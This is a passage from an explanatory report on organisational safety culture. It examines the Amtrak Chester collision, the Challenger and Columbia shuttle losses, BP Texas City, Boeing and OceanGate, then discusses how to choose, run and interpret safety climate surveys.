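The unions, however, feared that if they agreed to new safety protocols, Amtrak would use them to fire people for simple human errors. According to ProgramBusiness, railway and union officials also said crews sometimes skip shunts because they are under pressure to clear the track quickly and let trains through. After the crash, officials of the track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes, urged members to refuse to work without shunts. In the unions' account, the problems were production pressure and punishment, and the track workers' union was willing to delay trains for the sake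 of a safety rule.

Hard bargaining does not by itself indicate a poor safety culture. Unions exist partly to protect members from unfair discipline, and a union can fight bitterly over pay while cooperating on safety. A strong union may make the workplace safer, since a track worker who refuses a dangerous job is less likely to be punished if thousands of colleagues support him.

The minutes of the contract talks would be the best evidence here. They could show whether the unions objected to the safety measures themselves or only to the penalties, and whether either side offered a safety rule in exchange for something else, such as pay. It would also help to know whether the same unions joined similar programmes at other railways. If they did, Amtrak's management is the more likely source of the trouble.

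### Programmes that workers avoided

CBS News reported that Amtrak's unions refused to take part in two of its safety programmes. Workers were also too afraid to make proper use of close-call reporting, which protects staff from punishment when they report errors and near misses. Union leaders can reverse a refusal in one meeting, but a worker who has seen a colleague lose his job may stay silent for years.

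The fear plausibly came from Amtrak's ten "Cardinal Rules", since breaking any of them could lead to dismissal. The tenth covered failure to follow the procedures for protecting track workers, which was the kind of mistake the foremen made at Chester. If a foreman had once released a track too early and no train had come, his report would have been valuable, but unless he trusted the promise of protection, he would have expected to risk his job by making it. ENR's account of the hearing includes the charge that Amtrak's focus on compliance and punishment had "shut down the reporting of valuable safety information".

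Workers may also avoid a safety programme for less troubling reasons than fear, such as poor management or seeing no result from their reports. *Safety and Security* (2021), a report by Amtrak's inspector general, describes "mixed success" in the company's safety efforts and says that Amtrak abandoned an earlier programme, Safe-2-Safer, in 2017. To find out whether fear was the obstacle, an investigator could look at what had happened to people who reported their own mistakes. A trial would provide better evidence. If reports rise sharply in a department that gets credible protection but stay flat in a similar one that does not, fear was probably suppressing them.

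Schanoes concludes that enforcement "is the backbone of every robust safety culture", and he defends the threat of dismissal with a thought experiment. A superintendent arrives at the site ten minutes before the crash and finds a backhoe on an open track. The dispatcher has told her that a train is coming. Schanoes argues that once she has raised the alarm, she has to remove the workers responsible, however good their records, because they have endangered their own lives and other people's.

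He is probably right about the superintendent. But she saw the violation herself, and a reporting system is for the many violations that no manager sees. A company can punish people it catches taking reckless risks and still protect those who report honest errors. Amtrak's chief executive, Richard Anderson, took roughly this position before Congress in February 2018, saying that a safety culture needs reporting "at all levels" but does not tolerate recklessness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018). The difficulty is convincing workers that managers will distinguish fairly between recklessness and honest error.

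The three indicators may share a cause, so an assessor should not count them as independent evidence. A policy of dismissal could have frightened workers, led unions to reject the programmes and damaged labour relations. It could also have kept managers from learning what happened on the track, which would explain some of the inconsistent views.

### The regulator and the repairs

The board also found that the FRA had contributed to the accident by failing to require backup protection, such as shunts, for crews that depend on the dispatcher. It criticised the FRA for delaying regulation of railway safety programmes.

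The regulator also influenced drug testing. The driver and both workers who died tested positive for drugs, although the FRA could not determine whether this contributed to the accident. The board found that Amtrak had not effectively kept its safety-sensitive staff drug-free. Schanoes replies that federal testing requirements did not extend to track workers until May 2016, a month after the crash, and that railways rarely go beyond what the regulator demands. His reply weakens the finding as evidence about Amtrak in particular, since other railways would have had the same gap.

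The FRA responded to the accident largely through enforcement. It recommended that the driver, the lookout and both foremen lose their safety-sensitive jobs, and sought the maximum civil penalties for several violations. It also made Amtrak pause normal operations to concentrate on safety, and told the company to put the rules on shunts back in the manual.

The NTSB made 14 recommendations, nine to Amtrak, two to the FRA and three to unions, according to the copy of its press release published by SMART (2017), a transport workers' union. One called for maintenance equipment to work with positive train control, a system that brakes trains automatically. It enforces the limits that a foreman has set up with the dispatcher, so it could not have made up for the night foreman's early release of track 3 unless it could also detect the backhoe.

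In its 2018 follow-up, *Using Technology to Protect Maintenance-of-Way Employees*, the NTSB asked the FRA for guidance on backup protection. It also asked the FRA to study, and then require, devices that warn track workers of approaching trains, reasoning that people will not follow every rule every time. This recommendation would be just as sensible at a railway with an excellent culture.

Amtrak corrected its manual and training slides, and introduced random drug tests for track workers. By the time of the hearing it had also set up a compliance team, appointed a new vice president for safety, trained managers and introduced close-call reporting in two departments, as Wanek-Libman reports in *NTSB*, an article in Railway Age. In June 2019 Amtrak still had 25 open NTSB recommendations, according to the board's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019), though that number covers every accident, not only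 Chester. In April 2021 the Amtrak OIG found "significant progress" on a new safety programme. None of this establishes that the culture improved, because workers could still have been afraid to use the programmes.

### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Hindsight bias makes ordinary lapses look like obvious causes, and it is as much of a risk here as it was at Texas City. The board found, for example, that personal phone calls had distracted the dispatcher. Schanoes objects that there is no evidence of this, because the dispatcher recorded the handover correctly and did not send a train onto a track that was under protection. If train 89 had taken another track that morning, hardly anyone would have thought the calls worth mentioning.

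The problem grows with the number of failures. Investigators said that fixing any one of the issues might have prevented the accident, according to 6abc's *NTSB*, a local television report. With two dozen issues, it is easy to imagine how fixing each one would have changed the outcome, but some of these claims are trivial. For example, the board found that slower trains would have made the accident less severe, which is true of almost any collision. A good precaution would be to give assessors the files from ten work sites, including Chester, without telling them where the accident happened. If they could not pick out Chester, its defects were probably common.

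Like the inquiries at NASA and BP, the investigation had no comparison group, such as a similar railway without a recent fatal accident. Researchers rarely even have a survey from before the event, though they did for the Norwegian oil platform Snorre Alpha.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 5% of firms have a serious accident in a given period, and that workers are afraid to report errors in 90% of the firms that have an accident and in 60% of those that do not. Out of 1,000 firms, the numbers are:

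| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers afraid to report | 45 | 570 | 615 |
| Workers not afraid | 5 | 380 | 385 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 615 firms where workers are afraid, 45 have an accident, so finding fear raises the estimated chance of an accident from 5% to about 7%. Finding no fear is more informative here, because only 5 of the other 385 firms have an accident, or about 1.3%. An investigator who visits only the 50 firms with accidents will find fear in 45 of them and may well conclude that fear leads to accidents, without seeing the 570 firms that have fear but no accident.

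Several indicators can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Three independent indicators as strong as this one would raise the probability from 5% to about 15%. If all three come from the same dismissal policy, so that a firm with one always has the others, the second and third add no information and the probability stays at 7%.

After the accident at Chester, Amtrak and the FRA jointly watched track crews elsewhere for 74 days and recorded 74 failures in 179 observations. Other crews were evidently breaking rules too, even with inspectors present, so the two foremen were not an exception. However, failures of some kind were also common on days without a collision. The figures cover only Amtrak, so they cannot be used to judge whether it was worse than other railways.

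The NTSB's follow-up describes fatal accidents to track workers at two other companies in 2017, BNSF in South Dakota and the Long Island Rail Road in New York. Both crews relied on a lookout to warn them of trains. Investigators chose these cases, too, because somebody died, but they make it more plausible that protection relying on human attention will sometimes fail at any railway, whatever its culture.

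### Culture as a label

Critics also suspect that investigators use "culture" for whatever remains after they list the specific failures. Schanoes thinks that "safety culture" is largely a new name for operating practices, and that improving it means nothing unless the practices improve. An earlier accident at Chester gives him some support. In January 1988 another Amtrak train hit track maintenance equipment there, and the NTSB attributed the collision to failures of track protection and supervision in *Collision of Amtrak Train 66, The Night Owl, with On-Track Maintenance-of-Way Equipment* (1989). A defender of the cultural explanation could answer that two such accidents at the same place, 28 years apart, are what a lasting weakness in the company would produce.

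Explaining an accident by a weak safety culture can become circular. According to CBS News, an NTSB investigator inferred a weak safety culture from the unsafe conditions at the site. If the board then explains those conditions by the weak culture, it has only restated them. To avoid this, investigators need evidence of the culture that does not come from the accident itself, such as the dismissal rules, the unions' refusal to join the programmes or the later observations of other crews. The board had some evidence of this kind, so its diagnosis does more than restate the unsafe conditions.

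Culture is most useful here for explaining why a fault lasted. Schanoes says the root cause was the lack of a procedure for transferring foul time from one foreman to the next. He may well be right. A tired foreman at the end of a night shift made a mistake when he had no such procedure to follow, and explaining that doesn't require a theory of culture. But track crews change shifts all the time, and somebody had probably noticed the problem before. If workers were afraid to describe their own near misses, that would help explain why Amtrak had not fixed it. Investigators could test this by asking other foremen whether a handover had ever gone wrong and, if so, whom they had told.

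Investigators can reply to all these criticisms that they are not trying to forecast accidents. The NTSB describes its role as investigating, determining the probable cause and issuing recommendations. A fault is worth repairing if the repair would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost, even if most companies with that fault never have an accident. A supply of shunts or a joint call to the dispatcher easily meets that test.

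This is a good defence of the specific recommendations. It is less convincing for "inconsistent views of safety", because it is hard to say how a company would repair them or how anyone would know it had succeeded. It also doesn't help an assessor decide which of two railways is more dangerous. That comparison requires measuring the same indicators at companies that have not had an accident.

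## Conflicts between safety and production at NASA, BP, Boeing and OceanGate

At Amtrak, the evidence that punctuality outranked safety was mostly what workers told investigators. An inquiry has stronger evidence if it can find a specific disagreement between the people responsible for safety and those responsible for output. It can then trace who decided, on what grounds, and what happened to the person who objected. Investigators did this to varying degrees at NASA, BP, Boeing and OceanGate.

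When a manager overrules safety staff, how the manager reached the decision is usually better evidence about safety culture than the decision itself. Overruling them does not prove much by itself, because engineers raise many concerns that turn out to be unfounded, and a manager who accepted all of them would never launch anything.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because cold might stop the seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then withdrew it against their engineers' wishes.

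The engineers' data were weak. The worst leak past the seals had occurred on the coldest launch, at 53°F, but gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so a manager could reasonably say that the engineers had not shown cold to be the cause. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), a presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, criticised NASA for requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. When the data are too weak to prove either, requiring proof of danger lets the launch go ahead, whereas requiring proof of safety delays it.

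The commission also blamed schedule pressure, since NASA's rising flight rate had compressed training and left spare parts short. Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, thought this explanation incomplete. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Damage to the O-rings had first appeared in 1981. When it recurred, engineers and managers analysed it, concluded that the seals still had enough margin, and let the shuttle fly again. Each successful flight made the next case of damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, a term the NTSB's chairman later applied to Amtrak. By 1986, NASA's own procedures allowed the shuttle to fly with a known seal problem, so launching Challenger didn't require anyone to break a rule.

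She argued that the pattern also lasted because staff treated tight schedules and budgets as normal working conditions, so they did not see each compromise as a choice. Another reason was that information about the seals lost detail as it passed between departments, an effect she called structural secrecy.

Vaughan's account partly defends the managers. If she is right, an assessor looking for a manager who consciously put the schedule first may find nobody. The list of accepted exceptions is a better place to look. Engineers sometimes learn that a deviation is harmless, and then they are right to relax a limit, so the assessor needs to check whether anyone ran a test that could have shown harm. The Rogers Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had tested the joint adequately, although the problem kept returning.

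### Columbia: three requests for pictures

On 16 January 2003, about 81 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from the military, and each attempt failed. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia board used e-mails, logs and meeting transcripts to reconstruct how the attempts failed, and the record of who overruled whom is unusually complete for an accident.

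The first request for images came on 17 January from the group that examined the launch film. The other two came on 21 January from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers estimating the damage. One went by phone through a contractor's manager, and Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, e-mailed the other to his own department. Two shuttle managers contacted the Defense Department about getting the images. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the group managing the mission, asked several colleagues, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. They said no, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

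A contractor's manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked the engineers what this meant, most of them shrugged. They wanted images to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was serious before they could get them. The board called this a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe. The Rogers Commission had found the same reversal 17 years earlier.

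Rocha drafted an e-mail that described the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the NASA posters telling staff to say so if something was not safe. He showed a printed copy to a colleague but never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command, so an assessor who counted only formal objections would have missed his objection.

The engineers' findings also reached managers without their uncertainty. The team had used a model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, but they estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted damage deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the team discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. On 24 January they presented their analysis to a packed room and stressed how much was uncertain. An hour later, a manager summarised it for Ham's group without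 the charts. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

The engineers shared some of the responsibility with the managers. They had used a model far outside its tested range. On 27 January several of them, including Rocha, told a manager that they agreed there was no danger to the flight. They still wanted the pictures but had given up trying to meet the "mandatory" standard. Such a sign-off may show only that people have stopped arguing.

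Managers also had doubts. In an e-mail on 21 January, Ham called NASA's reasons for continuing to fly after an earlier foam strike "lousy". One reason was that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Like ten years without a refinery explosion, this was weak evidence of safety. Even with a 1 in 100 risk of loss on each flight, there would be about a one in three chance of completing 112 flights without a loss. If NASA had found its reasons flawed, its rules would have required it to delay the next mission, which Ham was due to help manage. That could have delayed the International Space Station. The board inferred that Ham's attention had shifted from Columbia to these possible delays. The e-mails support this inference but don't prove what she was thinking.

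Ham has said publicly that she did not know the Debris Assessment Team wanted images. A tile expert had repeatedly told managers that any damage would be a maintenance matter. NASA said in a briefing, according to a transcript published by SpaceRef, that it had no basis for treating the request as urgent and that this was "a judgment call". Mission notes give another reason, that nothing could be done even if the images showed damage.

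These defences are somewhat persuasive for Ham personally, but less so for NASA. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what pictures the military could take, and there was no evidence that anyone had tried to find out. The board also reported that a NASA study after the accident found that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew. NASA later asked for images of every mission, whether or not anyone thought them urgent, so engineers no longer had to prove that the images were needed.

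### A safety office without authority

NASA's safety staff had little part in the dispute over the images. An official in the headquarters safety office spoke to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, about possibly getting military images, but O'Connor deferred to the shuttle managers. The safety staff mentioned the debris strike only twice in their log for the mission.

The reporting lines help explain this. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), a later chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis,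 even when they had the tools to do better.

The safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for money. The board recommended giving the headquarters office its own funding and direct authority over these staff. It also wanted an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide on exceptions to technical requirements. Safety staff who work apart from a programme may learn about problems later and understand them less well, but even well-informed staff are of limited use as a check on a manager who controls their budget.

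The shuttle programme's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had handed responsibilities including safety oversight to contractors. But William Readdy, a senior NASA manager, testified in September 2001 that improvements to the shuttle had cut the risk by more than a factor of five. Spending less does not necessarily make an operation more dangerous, so an assessor needs to know which work the organisation stopped doing and who had warned against stopping it.

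### BP: budgets without an open dispute

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found much of its evidence about the Texas City explosion in BP's budget. BP had sought a 25% cut in costs in 1999 and another 25% for 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in poor repair. The explosion did not follow a single argument like the one over Columbia's wing.

Such cuts show that production took priority over safety only if managers knew, or should have known, that the cuts would affect safety. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (the Baker panel) was more cautious than the board on this point. It did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs, but it did find that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety required. Whether managers knew matters for a diagnosis, because better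 information can help a company that doesn't know what its repairs would cost, but one that knowingly refuses to pay for them needs different priorities.

The panel had 11 members, including Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose criticism of high-reliability theory appears earlier. Although BP paid for its work, Carolyn Merritt, who then led the Chemical Safety Board, described the panel as thorough, independent and credible in the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*. The report supports her description, since the panel found "material deficiencies" at all five refineries. If all five had serious deficiencies, those alone cannot explain why Texas City was the one that exploded.

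The panel's mix of methods let it compare what people at different levels believed. Managers tended to view process safety more favourably than operators and maintenance workers did. Such a gap has at least two explanations. Operators may see a leaking valve every day while managers see only the plan to replace it, or managers may know about the valve and have decided that it can wait. An assessor has to look at the valve and the repair records to find out which group is right.

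The panel's finding about injury rates, described earlier, helps explain how managers can put production ahead of safety without debate. If they judge safety by injuries and injuries are falling, they can cut maintenance without feeling that they have traded safety for money. Izundu reports that the panel criticised BP's management for failing to make process safety a core value across the refineries. The Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to add a director with expertise in process safety and to adopt new indicators. These changes would at least let the people approving the budget see the trade-off.

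BP accepted the panel's recommendations. It said it strongly disagreed with many of the Chemical Safety Board's findings but would consider the board's recommendations.

### Boeing: employees who act for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress ordered a review of safety management at companies to which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the certification of large airliners. The review panel, whose members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers, concentrated on Boeing. It examined more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. Its report, published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

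The panel's best-known finding is a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture. Some of the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. For example, the panel found that most of the employees it interviewed had a poor grasp of "just culture" and "reporting culture", two of the five components in Boeing's model. Boeing communicated its model poorly, but a mechanic who doesn't know these terms can still stop work over a missing bolt.

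The evidence about people who act for the regulator is more useful. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, approve designs, inspect aircraft and do other certification work on the FAA's behalf. The law requires them to do this independently of Boeing, which pays their salaries. After the crashes, Boeing separated the administration of this unit from its design engineers and business units. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but it found several that remained:

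- Managers could still influence a unit member's salary and place in the ranking for furloughs, or temporary layoffs.
- An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced pay and promotion, took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.
- Managers could be asked to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting line.

Some unit members also said that their managers had begun to treat them differently, or that they had been given new assignments they had not asked for. The panel did not say how many, and a company can reassign an engineer for ordinary reasons. An investigator could test for retaliation by comparing the later pay and assignments of unit members who refused an approval with those of similar colleagues who did not. The panel asked Boeing for measures of whether its reforms were working, but Boeing provided none.

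Reporting lines within the regulator also matter. FAA staff told the panel that in some cases FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either group. An engineer who resists pressure inside the company can still be overruled if the company appeals to someone more senior at the regulator.

Product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual bonus award for 2022, a rare measure of how much the company rewarded executives for safety. The figure somewhat understates their incentive, because Boeing had adopted a rule in 2020 that allowed it to reclaim executives' bonuses over serious safety violations. But executives think about the bonus every year and may never expect the rule to apply to them.

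Readers cannot check much of the panel's evidence, because nondisclosure agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. Some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The panel included the head of the FAA office that oversees Boeing's certification work, but it still criticised the FAA.

Boeing replied that there was "more work to do" and that it would learn from the findings, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. Its chief executive, Dave Calhoun, urged staff to speak up. The panel had already observed that Boeing, whose slogan was "Seek, Speak & Listen", paid plenty of attention to speaking but little or none to seeking and listening. In its September 2024 update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed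 with all 53 recommendations and said it was tracking their completion.

### The door plug and what Boeing changed

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found in June 2025 that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair damaged rivets, and nobody made the required record of its removal. Without that record, nothing prompted an inspector to check that the bolts were back.

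The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the process for removing parts. It added that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct repeated and systemic problems with that process. As far as the record shows, no production manager overruled a safety specialist. The aircraft moved along the line because nothing in the system gave anyone a reason to stop it, so an assessor who looked only for overruled objections would have found none.

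Boeing has since changed some of the incentives that the expert panel examined. In March 2024 it announced that safety and quality measures would determine 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft division. That is a large share, but its effect depends on what the measures count. Rewarding a low number of reported defects, for example, could discourage reporting.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the unit member had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalties and pointed to the safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024. The alleged pressure predates that plan, so it supports the panel's concern about pressure on unit members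 but does not show whether the pressure has continued.

### OceanGate: the treatment of objectors

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded during a dive, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan in January 2018 and wrote a report on its defects. He was particularly worried that the company had not properly tested the carbon-fibre hull for flaws. OceanGate dismissed him within days. He filed a whistleblower complaint with OSHA, the workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him for breach of confidentiality. The two sides settled later that year, and Lochridge dropped his complaint.

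OceanGate argued in the lawsuit that Lochridge was not an engineer and had refused to accept what the company's lead engineer told him. That is a fair reason to seek a second opinion. However, OceanGate chose not to have Titan certified by an independent marine classification society. It argued in 2019 that certification was slow to adapt to innovation and that operators' mistakes caused most marine accidents. Without certification, no outside engineer with the power to refuse approval would settle the disagreement between Lochridge and the company.

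The US Coast Guard's 2025 report on the disaster described a toxic workplace culture at OceanGate. It found that the company had fired senior staff and used the threat of dismissal to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. It also criticised OSHA's slow handling of Lochridge's complaint. After the report appeared, OceanGate offered condolences and said it had stopped operating and put its resources into cooperating with the inquiry.

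Of the four organisations, OceanGate left the clearest evidence of how the conflict was resolved, because Lochridge's written report of his doubts about the hull and his later dismissal are both dated. The case is also unusual because Rush, who ran the company, piloted the submersible himself, so he evidently believed it was safe. A chief executive who risks his own life can still suppress information that would have changed his mind. The dismissal probably also affected the employees who stayed, since any colleague who later doubted the hull knew that Lochridge had been dismissed after putting such doubts in writing.

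### Evidence about who wins

The same kinds of evidence recur in these inquiries, and an assessor can ask for most of them before an accident:

| Evidence | What to ask for | Sign that production wins | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | Who sets the pay, promotion and assignments of safety staff | The manager whose work they check | Safety staff need to work closely with the programme |
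| Budgets | Safety work that managers cut or postponed, and any warnings against it | Cuts went ahead without an answer to the warnings | The work had little value, or a cheaper method replaced it |
| Burden of proof | The wording of launch or release criteria, and past exceptions | Work continues unless somebody proves danger | The hazard is minor and well understood |
| Fate of objections | Each objection from first message to final decision | It disappears from summaries and minutes, or gets no reply | Staff resolved it informally |
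| Treatment of objectors | Pay, assignments and departures over the next two years | Objectors do worse than similar colleagues | Poor performance that managers had recorded before the objection |

The burden of proof may be the most useful of these because it can show up in routine decisions, when no one is in open conflict, and is hard to disguise. An assessor can pick ten recent decisions to proceed and ask what would have happened if the evidence had been inconclusive. If managers cannot name a case where missing data caused a delay, the written rule about proving safety probably has little effect.

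It matters that assessors pick the decisions at random. Staff will point to the disputes that still anger them, which could make the company look reckless. Managers will point to the launches they postponed, which could make the same company look careful.

The share of safety objections that managers accept can also mislead, because it leaves out concerns that staff never raise. Suppose that safety staff at each of two companies see 40 problems worth raising in a year. At the first company, staff raise all 40 and managers accept 20 of the objections. At the second, staff raise only 4 and managers accept them all. The second company has the higher acceptance rate, 100% against 50%, but its safety staff prevailed on only a tenth of the problems they saw, compared with half at the first.

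Those 36 concerns leave few traces. Rocha's unsent e-mail survived because he printed it, and the board found it because it was investigating seven deaths. In a year without an accident, an assessor would have to learn of such concerns from staff, and frightened employees may be more willing to mention them in an anonymous survey than in an interview.

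## Running a safety culture survey and reading its results

Even if frightened employees voice their concerns in an anonymous survey, averaging the answers can easily hide those concerns. Whether it does depends on the assessor's choices at each step, from picking the questionnaire to interviewing people about the results. Most companies call this a safety culture survey, although it measures safety climate.

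### Choosing a questionnaire

The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first safety climate scale in 1980. He tested its 40 questions in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Later questionnaires kept many of his themes and adapted them to particular kinds of work.

*Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) describes a questionnaire first tested on building sites in five Nordic countries. It is now used in every sector, and *The Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire* (2026), a summary from NFA, the Danish research centre that maintains it, counts over 950 studies and 140,000 respondents. Hospitals mostly choose between two others. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) grew out of a survey of aircrews and kept about a quarter of its questions, according to NexusIPE, an American website on teamwork in health care. The US Agency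 for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes the other, and its *SOPS® Hospital Survey* page encourages hospitals to use the 2019 version. For offshore oil workers, *Safety climate and safety culture in health care and the petroleum industry* (Olsen, 2009) used a Norwegian questionnaire, NORSCI.

| Questionnaire | Main purpose | What it covers | Example in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zohar's scale | Measure climate in industrial companies | Management's involvement, training, inspections, communication, the safety officer's standing | Does the safety officer have much status here? |
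| NOSACQ-50 | Diagnose work groups and track changes | Managers' priorities, fairness and willingness to involve staff; workers' commitment, acceptance of risk, communication and trust in safety systems | Do we break safety rules to finish on time? |
| SAQ | Compare clinical areas | Teamwork, safety climate, job satisfaction, recognition of stress, views of management, working conditions | Would I feel safe as a patient here? |
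| AHRQ hospital survey | Let hospitals assess themselves and compare results | Teamwork, handovers, learning from errors, support from supervisors and managers | Do staff feel that their mistakes are held against them? |
| NORSCI | Track climate offshore over time | Several aspects of climate, including readiness to stop dangerous work | Do I stop work when it becomes dangerous? |

A survey for a nuclear plant could take its headings from the NRC's nine traits and ask, for example, whether staff can raise a concern without retaliation.

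An assessor who wants to compare results with other organisations needs to use a standard questionnaire unaltered. AHRQ's *Survey of Patient Safety Culture* accepts hospitals into its comparison database only if they keep every question in the original wording and order. But a standard questionnaire may not cover the conflict that matters most in a particular company. NOSACQ-50, for instance, groups "managers and supervisors" together, because Kines and colleagues doubted that workers could tell the levels apart and separate questions would have doubled or tripled its length. A worker with a careful supervisor and a reckless chief executive therefore cannot report the difference. Zohar and Luria (2005) treat organisation-wide climate and subunit climate separately, which is the better approach where senior managers and local supervisors may want different things.

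Many NOSACQ-50 questions begin "We who work here", because Kines and colleagues wanted each person to describe the group rather than their own attitudes. People may also find it easier to admit that "we" break rules than that "I" do. The SAQ also asks people about their own attitudes, so high scores on the two questionnaires don't mean the same thing. Beus et al. (2019) complain that it is often unclear whether safety climate researchers are studying the same phenomenon.

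Length is the other trade-off. Jagtman, Koornneef and colleagues (2014) report in *Methodological issues and pitfalls of short safety culture questionnaires* that such questionnaires usually have 100 to 150 questions and can have 250. They gave a much shorter one, with 25 statements on safety culture and a few further questions, to an aviation group that flies rescue, firefighting and offshore missions in eight countries. It was supposed to take ten minutes, but many people took longer, partly because they had so much to add. Nearly half of the respondents wrote comments, which filled over 130 pages. Jagtman and colleagues accept that so few statements cannot measure each dimension of safety culture accurately, and they intended the answers as a starting point for interviews.

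### Deciding whom to ask and protecting them

It is usually best to survey everyone. A random sample of 100 people from a company of 1,000 would include, on average, only two members of a 20-person safety team, and the assessor could conclude nothing useful from two answers. The assessor should also get a count of staff by department and job before the survey starts. Jagtman and colleagues had no such count for each type of job in each country, so they could not tell whether pilots had replied less often than office staff.

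The assessor then has to choose between an anonymous survey, in which nobody can link answers to a person, and a confidential one, in which the organiser could but promises not to. AHRQ's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, Version 2.0 User's Guide* (2019) covers this choice. A confidential survey lets the organiser remind only those who haven't replied, but it requires employees to trust the organiser, and the employees with the most to report may be the least trusting.

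Removing names is not enough to keep survey answers confidential, because a reader can often work out who belongs to a small group. The survey company Effectory reports a group's score only if at least five people took part, according to its *Confidentiality and the number of respondents*. For the same reason, Jagtman and colleagues left the scores of three directors at one operating company out of their tables.

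A minimum group size can fail to protect anonymity if the report lets readers subtract one group from another. Suppose a department of 23 people has a mean score of 3.0, and the report also gives a mean of 3.2 for its 20 engineers. The department's scores add up to 69 and the engineers' to 64, so the other three people's scores add up to 5, a mean of about 1.7, and their manager can tell that they are unhappy.

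A drawback of these rules is that a safety team of four would not appear in the results at all. An outside assessor could interview the four and report their concerns in general terms, but only if the concerns don't reveal who raised them.

### Checking who replied

A low response rate, like the one in the FAA safety office's survey of its staff, can badly distort the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 employees answer and 32 of them (80%) are favourable. If only 24 of the 60 who didn't answer (40%) are favourable, the true figure for all employees is 56%, not 80%.

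An assessor can calculate how much the employees who didn't reply could change a survey result. Suppose 40 of 100 employees reply and 80% of the replies are favourable. The true figure for all 100 would be 32% if none of the other 60 were favourable, and 92% if all of them were. With 80 replies, again 80% favourable, the range would be 64% to 84%. A high response rate is valuable mainly because it narrows this range.

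The overall response rate can also hide large differences between groups. In the aviation survey, 68% of staff responded, but the rate ranged from 37% to 78% between countries. One country supplied more than half of the answers although it had only 46% of the staff. A group-wide average would therefore over-represent that country's staff, and a director reading it might not realise that in two countries at least 60% of employees hadn't answered.

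An assessor can get some indication of what employees who didn't respond think by comparing those who answered at once with those who answered only after a reminder. If the late answers are more negative, the missing ones may be more negative still. This is only weak evidence, because some people are too busy to reply promptly or at all.

Some replies will be worthless too. NOSACQ-50 mixes positive and negative statements, so an attentive person cannot agree with all of them. When Kines and colleagues tested it on 753 construction workers, they excluded 93 who had apparently answered without noticing the negative statements. They also found that mixing the statements caused a problem, because positive and negative statements on the same subject tended to cluster separately in the analysis.

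### Testing whether the questions belong together

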